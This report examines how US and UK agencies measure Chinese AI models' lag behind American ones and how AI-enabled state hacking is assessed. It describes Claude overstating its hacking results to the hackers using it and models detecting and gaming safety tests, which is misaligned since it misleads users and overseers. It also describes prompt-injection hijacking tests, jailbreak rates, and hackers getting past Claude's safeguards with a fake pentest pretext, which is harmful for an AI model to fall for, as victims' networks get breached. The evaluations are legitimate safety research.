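The Pentagon had meanwhile closed the one office dedicated to comparing both sides. In a memo of 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the "disestablishment" of the Office of Net Assessment. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025) reports that civilian staff were to move to other jobs in the department, military staff to return to their services, and contracting officials to end all of the office's contracts. The memo also gave Hegseth's deputy 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with the secretary's priorities.

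Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025) puts the cost of the office and its dozen or so staff at $10 million to $20 million a year and the Pentagon's budget at $850 billion, so closing the office saved at most 0.0024% of the budget. The Pentagon's official reason was to put resources into the most pressing national security challenges.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had scrutinised the office for years, called it "wasteful and ineffective". In February he had asked Hegseth for a list of the net assessments it had produced since 2007, implying that it might have stopped doing its main job. Other critics thought it had neglected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favour of possible wars in the distant future.

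There was also a political grievance against the office. An academic with contracts from it had been an FBI informant in the investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025) recounts that, the day after the memo, a Pentagon social media account accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". Given that post, the article seems right to conclude that politics was at least part of the motive.

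Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist, objected that the department was giving up an office that had helped leaders through the Cold War just as a similar rivalry was under way. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat, called the decision "shortsighted", and Andrew Krepinevich argued in an article for CNAS that the Pentagon should urgently revisit it. Neither Krepinevich, who had worked in the office, nor Mahnken, who leads a think tank that had long received money from it, was a neutral observer. The RSIS article went furthest, calling the closure "a major win for China". That seems overstated for an office of a dozen people, but the article's more modest point, that analysts who fear for their jobs may tell leaders what they want to hear, is more convincing.

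In October 2025 Hegseth restored the office with a smaller budget. The *Washington Post* wrote in its headline that he "restores, downgrades" it, according to *Office of Net Assessment* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia article. The page lists no director after James Baker, whose term ended the day the office closed, but this is only weak evidence that the post is empty. The office's current staff size and budget are not publicly known either.

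Little is known about the office's work on AI. Its recent China studies included a concept for opening a war by destroying China's long-range radars, but no net assessment of American and Chinese AI by the office is public. One may exist, since some of its studies went to only one or two readers. It is therefore unclear whether the closure interrupted any such work, or how good that work was.

### Cuts to long-range forecasting

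In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy and moved the council from CIA headquarters to ODNI's. The deputy had previously run the council's Strategic Futures Group, which looked decades ahead. Gabbard's office said it was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Critics said she was punishing the two officials for an assessment that contradicted the president's claims about a Venezuelan gang.

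In August Gabbard announced that she would cut ODNI's staff by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year. She abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which had been preparing the 2025 edition of *Global Trends*. The council had published this report every four years since 1997, in time for each new presidential term. ODNI said that the draft broke the agencies' analytic standards to push a political agenda. It did not publish the draft, so outsiders can't judge the accusation.

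The group was better suited to studying the long-term factors that affect how countries compare in AI, such as energy, education, population and the growth of chip industries. It would have been a poor place to estimate whether DeepSeek was four or eight months behind. Within five months the government had closed two of the offices best placed to study those long-term factors. The Cipher Brief's writer had wanted the council to do more technology forecasting and share more of it with the public.

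### New orders to watch foreign AI

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, between the two rounds of cuts at ODNI. It contains three instructions about assessing foreign AI, each for a different kind of evidence.

Under the plan, the intelligence agencies were to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security, working with the Energy Department, CAISI and White House staff. CAISI was to evaluate the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It was also to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, test Chinese models for political censorship and publish the results of those censorship tests. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were to keep updating joint "AI net assessments" of how far American, competitor and adversary security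 services had adopted AI tools.

The last instruction is the most relevant to comparing armed forces, because it covers adoption by both sides, which model tests can't measure. It came four months after Hegseth had closed the office with the most experience of such work. The plan does not mention that office, set deadlines or provide money. CAISI has published its tests, but no joint assessment of adoption has appeared in public, perhaps only because the agencies are keeping it secret.

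Section 1535 of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year orders the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, to be led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that lawmakers had unveiled the act's compromise text in early December 2025.

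*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) sets out the committee's duties. The committee must assess where adversaries' AI may be heading in technology, operations and doctrine, including any attempt to build AGI. It must also analyse the threats that such systems would pose and develop options for countering them. On the American side, it must forecast the development of advanced models and work out how they would affect the Pentagon's own operations. These duties cover most of what a net assessment needs, but the committee could fulfil them by writing about each side separately, without comparing the two.

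The law gives the committee no staff or budget and requires it to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its senior members will hand the work to people with less authority. Forecasting an adversary's route to AGI would be difficult even for a full-time team with access to secret intelligence, and a committee of busy deputies will mostly have to rely on whatever the agencies already have.

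The Pentagon was supposed to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. In a letter published in March in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks stressed the committee's importance for competition with China and asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed or had met, although the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either. The committee is due to dissolve at the end of 2027.

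## 2025 and 2026: governments test Chinese models

DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Foreign governments could therefore run strong Chinese models on their own servers and test them. CAISI published its first test of Chinese models in September 2025 and five more over the following year, one of them jointly with UK AISI. The tests gave officials a measured gap, which the threat assessments had lacked, but for one model the measurements ranged from about two months to eight.

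### Running a rival's model

The procedure in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is typical. Testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and installed them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to offer that version to customers. They repeated two tests whose results Z.ai had published and got matching scores, which suggested that they had installed the model properly and that compression had barely reduced its performance.

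A company that hosts its own model can see a tester's questions, block the account or quietly switch to another version, but it can't do any of this once the tester has the weights.

American models are harder for the government to test at full strength because it needs their makers' cooperation. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their outer safeguards, such as filters that block hacking requests, switched off. Ordinary customers get the filtered versions, so for a criminal hacker the practical gap between the two countries' models is smaller than the measured gap.

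### The tests of 2025

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in programming and hacking. CAISI also tried to hijack the models by hiding malicious instructions in the material they were working on. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow those instructions. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round refusals, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

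Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates". The tests did show an American lead, but CAISI did not yet express it in months, so a reader could not tell whether DeepSeek was six months or two years behind.

CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking next and published the results in December, five weeks after the model's release. It called Kimi the most capable Chinese model so far but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. On one of two hacking benchmarks, Kimi solved 50.5% of tasks and V3.1 solved 36.7%. On the other, both solved 40%.

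Kimi's simple average across CAISI's eight scores is 72.6%, and the average for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 is 72.8%. But Opus 4 was well ahead in programming and on the first hacking benchmark, while Kimi was 11 to 18 points ahead in mathematics. An analyst worried about cyberattacks could reasonably have ranked the two models differently from one worried about scientific competition.

### From answers to a score

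CAISI's later reports combine many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A student who gets 60% on an easy paper may be weaker than one who gets 50% on a hard paper, so the method estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student together. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. On the scale in its charts, which resembles chess ratings, the chance that a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* is

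p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to connect them. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

A 400-point gap multiplies the odds of success by ten. If the stronger model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10, or one success in 11 attempts, about 9%. If the stronger model solves a task 90% of the time (9 to 1), the weaker one has odds of 0.9 to 1 and solves it 47% of the time. If the stronger model solves it 99% of the time, the weaker one solves it 91% of the time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described 400 points as a tenfold jump in the *probability* of success, which is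 impossible for any task the weaker model solves more than 10% of the time.

Easy tests therefore reveal little about strong models. In this method, the information from one answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task. This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and 0.03 for one it solves 97% of the time, so an answer to the easier task gives about a ninth as much information. The problem is growing because benchmarks quickly become too easy. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to stay hard for years "are saturated in months".

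CAISI estimates the lag in months by plotting the scores of each country's record-setting models against their release dates and fitting a straight line through each country's points. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how much earlier the American line reached a given score. A simpler method is to find an American model that scored about the same as a Chinese model and count the months between their releases.

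### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It used nine benchmarks in five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark and content | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real programs | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
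| Software | PortBench: rewriting tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience: olympiad and PhD-level problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2: puzzles | 79% | 63% | not given | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
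| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined score | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek's model scored 800, plus or minus 28 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so DeepSeek's model would solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving. CAISI found that DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The two trend lines were also roughly eight months apart.

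If GPT-5 was at about 800 points in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 was at 1260 in April 2026, the American frontier rose by about 58 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error equals about half a month. A different choice of tests could easily matter more, since 100 extra points would have cut the lag from eight months to a little over six.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, however, its own results showed V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which the Chinese model did well, but DeepSeek had made no such commitment.

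In the same evaluation, DeepSeek's model cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. Across the seven, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In September 2025, by contrast, CAISI had found that an American model did similar work for 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model.

### GLM-5.2 and the British measurement

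Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. CAISI rated the model level with GPT-5.2 overall, released six months earlier, and with Opus 4.6 in hacking, released four months earlier. Z.ai had placed its model between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, below the 60% Opus 4.6 scored in May.

In the same month the British government published its first comparison of this kind, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). UK AISI gave each open-weight model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. A technically minded novice could solve the easiest, while the hardest needed more than ten years' experience. UK AISI then identified the closed model with the most similar results to each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty.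 Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, gives Opus 4.6 as 4.3 months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

CAISI and UK AISI used different hacking tasks, and both found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that the result did not depend on one test.

UK AISI also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers. A human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model released just under seven months earlier. From the two tests together, UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months. It had privately measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

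That range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when new. DeepSeek therefore lagged by more than seven months on that test. UK AISI put less weight on the network results because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model can get stuck either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

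The lag matters to Britain mainly because it gives the country time to prepare. Companies that use the best closed models to find and fix flaws have a few months before attackers can download something similar. The Chinese models' lower prices make this more urgent. At advertised rates, one long run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

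Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI did not wait for the weights and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the release. The assessment covered fewer tests than usual because of how they had to access the model.

The main test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit in stages, from crashing V8 to making it run any code the attacker chooses.

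| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable American models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026) adds that later steps are harder, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than 17/32 of the work. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial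 access to their networks.

They did not give a lag in months, and Kimi's combined hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone. Kimi did better than GLM-5.2, which matched a model from February, but worse on ExploitBench than GPT-5.5, which came out in April and scored 41% in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment. That puts Kimi roughly three to five months behind. Such estimates are imprecise, because GLM-5.2 itself scored 21% on ExploitBench in one report and 24% in the other.

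The Decoder suggested that Kimi was weak at hacking because Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking answers. This explanation fits the results, but Moonshot may instead have spent less effort on hacking.

### GLM-5.3 and the six-month assumption

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen security controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* attributes every improvement to further training of the model underlying GLM-5.2, and reports that scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled. GLM-5.3 came only two months after GLM-5.2, so a government estimate from July was already out of date.

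In September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) then reported tests by Anthropic. In these tests GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April, was strong at building complete attacks by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and benefits if customers and lawmakers see Chinese models as dangerous. But Anthropic gains little commercially by saying that a free rival has caught up with a model it thought too risky to release widely.

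The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited these findings in a November report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees concluded that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. The estimated gap had barely changed, since UK AISI had already measured a four-month gap on short hacking tasks in July. But UK AISI had warned that this result could not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese company had matched much of that jump four months later.

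A week after the committee's report, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. This is compatible with the committee's description of hacking in 2026, because Ahmed was describing where Chinese models might be heading.

### Why the measurements disagree

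Public rankings usually show a smaller gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, put it at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the figure was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three months. CNAS gave a longer range of 3 to 12 months in a report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

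The lag can vary a great deal even for a single model:

| Who measured | What they measured | Chinese model | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its chosen benchmarks | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network | V4 Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| CAISI | Five domains | V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |
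| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Four domains | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |

The choice of tasks and the way of averaging them probably explain most of the differences. CAISI's own scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro can produce almost any conclusion:

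| Average of CAISI's May 2026 scores | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five science and mathematics benchmarks | 90.6% | 88.8% | 94.0% |
| All nine benchmarks, equally weighted | 72.1% | 76.9% | 86.6% |
| The five domains, equally weighted | 63.1% | 70.7% | 83.1% |
| PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 only | 45.0% | 61.5% | 78.5% |

On science and mathematics, the Chinese model is slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 and 3.4 points behind GPT-5.5, about the same gap as in Bloomberg's October figure. On the two benchmarks whose tasks are not public, it is 33.5 points behind GPT-5.5. CAISI weights each domain equally, so hacking and abstract reasoning make up two-fifths of the total, though each has only one benchmark. CAISI left abstract reasoning out of the July assessment, so part of the apparent fall from eight months to six may come from the change of tests.

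A percentage gap also looks small because most benchmarks mix easy tasks with nearly impossible ones. If the stronger model solves three tasks 99%, 50% and 1% of the time, a model 460 points weaker would solve them about 88%, 7% and 0.1% of the time. Their averages are 50% and 31%, which are 19 percentage points apart, although the stronger model solves the middle task about seven times as often.

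The lag is usually smallest on the day a Chinese model comes out, so the date of an estimate matters. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September. It fell because American companies had released several new models. An official who quotes July's ranking in September will underestimate the American lead.

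The American models used for comparison change too. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, the best American score on ExploitBench was Mythos Preview's 57%. Two weeks later, in the Kimi test, the leading American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 was therefore 25 points behind the first figure and 44 behind the second. The gap also depends on whether the comparison includes models like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. CAISI's May chart covered "publicly released" models, which is the fairer comparison for consumers. A military planner would want to include restricted models, because the American government may be able to use them.

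The best lag for an official to quote depends on the decision. UK AISI's hacking figure suits a bank deciding how fast to fix its software, while CAISI's overall figure is better for judging general progress. Both figures measure how long ago an American model reached a Chinese model's current level, and neither forecasts how long China will need to match today's best American model.

### The dispute over CAISI's method

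One objection is that outsiders cannot check the tests that lowered Chinese models' scores the most. CAISI has not published PortBench's tasks, and in May it promised only a fuller description later. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tasks are faulty or happen to suit the way American models work.

Evaluators have strong reasons to keep test tasks secret, however. Developers train models on much of the internet, including published benchmarks and discussions of the answers, so a model can score well by remembering solutions. Developers can also train a model on similar problems until its score rises. Keeping the tasks secret prevents the model from memorising the answers and makes it much harder to train for the test.

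DeepSeek's model scored 74% on the public software benchmark and 44% on the hidden one, PortBench. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%, so DeepSeek's drop is only weak evidence that its model had memorised answers. PortBench may just be harder. DeepSeek also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public. The hidden tests are valuable mainly because memorised answers can't inflate the scores.

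Another objection is that CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in reporting a large American lead, just as it had an interest in a low count of Huawei's chips. Lutnick's statement gave critics good reason to worry, but CAISI's results are less one-sided. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was often cheaper than its American rival, and that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. Deliberate bias is also less likely because CAISI committed to a fixed set of benchmarks and agreed with UK AISI about GLM-5.2's hacking ability. The risk of bias is greater in the choice of domains and in the press releases than in the scoring.

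The most serious technical criticism is that CAISI and UK AISI adapt their tests too little to each model. For tasks that require many steps, CAISI uses a standard program in which the model repeatedly thinks, uses a tool and reads the result. A developer or a skilled hacker would tune that program to the model. Even trivial adjustments can change scores substantially. CAISI used Z.ai's instructions for formatting answers to the mathematics problems, and GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without them, a bigger difference than the gap Bloomberg reported in October.

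Limits on length may also penalise models that write a lot before they reach an answer. UK AISI accepts that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" open models because the setup was not tuned for them. When it raised the limit on short tasks from 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) to 50 million, each Chinese model still matched the same closed models. This is good evidence that the limit did not skew the comparison on short tasks, but the check did not cover the simulated network. CAISI's standard program comes from Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, so if both institutes use that program, agreement between their results cannot rule out a shared error.

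The statistical model uses one number to describe an AI model's ability in everything, even though DeepSeek V4 Pro was better than Opus 4.6 at mathematics and much worse at hacking. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking puzzles on V4 Pro and used the statistical model to fill in the rest, so the 32% in its table is partly a prediction. Hacking made up a fifth of the overall result, and the margin of error of 28 points probably understates the uncertainty.

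A newer difficulty is that models can detect when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that the rate at which Chinese models did this rose within months from almost zero to nearly the American rate. V4 Pro, for instance, described a scenario in its reasoning as probably fictional. This matters most for safety tests, where a model may behave better because it detects that it is being tested, and less for mathematics problems, which a model has little reason to fail.

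Publication of these assessments is also uncertain. By June 2026 the Trump administration had reportedly told the government's testers to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). If it did, the order did not stop the later assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. CNAS urged the Commerce Department to issue a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. CAISI took a month to assess GLM-5.2, and even its reduced test of Kimi K3 took a week. A three-day deadline would warn companies earlier but give testers even less time to learn how to get the best out of an unfamiliar model.

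## 2024 to 2026: judging AI-enabled hacking from observed operations

Laboratory tests measure how well a model can break into networks built for testing. To learn what foreign hackers already do with AI on real networks, governments depend on detected intrusions. Much of the published evidence comes from the American companies whose models the hackers used.

### From one intrusion to a state's capability

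An investigator of a network break-in has logs, copies of the attacker's programs and perhaps the address of a rented server. To judge a foreign state's ability to hack with AI from this evidence, the investigator must determine whether the attacker used AI, identify the attacker, and decide how typical the operation was.

A log doesn't record whether a person or a model composed a command. Speed is a clue, but hackers have automated their work with ordinary scripts for decades. The company that runs the model has much better evidence, because it can read the hackers' instructions and the model's replies. If the hackers run an open-weight model on their own servers, no company has those records.

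Analysts usually identify a state's hackers by comparing their servers, programs, targets, working hours and language mistakes with those of earlier campaigns. AI weakens some of these clues, because a model writes fluent English for anyone and an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools) can work through the night. Even when analysts identify the hackers correctly, the operation is evidence of the hackers' abilities, not those of their country's AI industry. For example, a Chinese group that breaks into networks with an American model has shown that it can obtain that model and use it well.

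The biggest difficulty is that analysts see only the operations that are detected, so the share of known cases involving AI can differ greatly from the true share. Suppose 10% of a state's operations use AI agents, and defenders catch 10% of the operations that don't. If the agents are clumsy and defenders catch 40% of the operations that use them, AI will appear in 31% of the cases analysts see (0.04 out of 0.13). If AI helps the hackers hide and defenders catch only 5% of those operations, it will appear in about 5% of cases.

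### What the model companies reported

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts used by five hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used OpenAI's models to look things up, translate technical papers, debug code and draft phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files). OpenAI thought its models gave such users only limited help beyond what existing tools offered. Microsoft had not yet seen a particularly novel attack that depended on AI.

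Google reached a similar conclusion about its Gemini models in January 2025. It found that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, and judged that they were becoming more productive without gaining new abilities. Iranian groups used it most, and Russian groups used it very little. Google suggested that the Russian groups might be avoiding Western services so as not to be watched, or running models on their own machines. If either guess was right, ranking countries by their use of Gemini would have put Russia far too low.

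In November 2025 Google reported that hackers from Russian military intelligence had targeted Ukraine with malware that used a language model to write some of its commands. Google called it the first such malware it had seen in a live operation. The hackers used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than a Russian model.

Governments can add intercepted messages, informants and victims' reports to AI companies' accounts of these operations, but they can't easily replace those accounts, because only the company has the full record of what a customer asked its model. The company also decides which cases to publish, when to publish them and how much evidence to include.

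### The campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

Anthropic published one such report on 13 November 2025. It said that in mid-September it had detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closed the group's accounts and told the authorities. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

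The hackers chose the targets themselves and built a system that split each attack into small tasks for copies of Claude. They got around Claude's safeguards partly by telling it that it was working for a security firm on a legitimate test. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from exploring a network to breaking in. The hackers relied mostly on widely available tools rather than custom malware.

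Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The *Wall Street Journal* reported as many as four, or about 13% of the targets. That rate is hard to judge because nobody has published one for a human team attacking the same organisations. Claude also exaggerated its results. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its findings.

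The meaning of the 80% to 90% figure depends on what Anthropic counted. If it is a share of the labour that people would otherwise have done, one operator could do the work of five to ten. But if Anthropic counted actions, many of them may have been scans that an ordinary script could have run, and the labour saved would be much less. Anthropic also corrected its first description of the attack's speed, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

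Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders use to look for the same attacker. Anthropic also did not name the victims or explain how it had identified the group. Outsiders therefore have to take the attribution on trust. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, because it sells Claude to defenders and argued in the same report that they need such models. But it also admitted that spies had misused Claude for some time before it stopped them, and a company is less likely to invent a story that makes it look bad.

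Anthropic's account is good evidence that an agent could do much of the work of a real spying campaign in September 2025, because the company had records of what its model did. It is weaker evidence that the Chinese state was responsible, and weaker still of how Chinese state hackers usually work. The hackers may have used Claude because Chinese models were not yet good enough, or because an American service made their traffic look less suspicious. Groups using Chinese models on their own servers would not have appeared in Anthropic's records.

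### The British forecasts

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published the most explicit official forecasts about AI and hacking. It says it combines secret intelligence with academic research, public sources and industry knowledge, so its evidence probably includes company reports. Tech Monitor reported that when the minister Pat McFadden presented the May 2025 assessment, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment".

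NCSC's analysts use the probability scale of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for standards across British intelligence analysis. The scale resembles the American one but leaves gaps between its bands, so that analysts don't spend time arguing over whether something is 79% or 81% likely.

| British term | British range | Nearest American range |
|---|---|---|
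| Remote chance | 0–5% | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–75% | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 95–99% |

"Realistic possibility" is the term most likely to mislead, because here it means almost even odds, while in ordinary English it could describe a 10% chance.

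NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. Its analysts expected AI to help different attackers with different tasks, and used a table to rate the help as "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" or "significant uplift", in ascending order.

| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised criminals | Less skilled hackers |
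|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
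| Finding and removing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

NCSC's table is more useful than a general statement that AI will make hacking worse, because later events can prove individual cells wrong. NCSC named no countries, but it explained why it expected the most capable states to gain most in advanced operations. It said these states had money and experts, and that there was a realistic possibility that some had enough malware to train a model that could write new malware that evaded detection.

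However, the assessment includes a weak test of whether it was right. NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively, but attacks can also increase because of a war, a rise in cryptocurrency prices or a newly discovered flaw in popular software.

In May 2025 NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be in finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. NCSC had previously expected the main benefit to come from deceiving people. The paper considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 and said skilled hackers would have to stay involved. It also warned that technical surprise was likely.

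### How the forecasts have done

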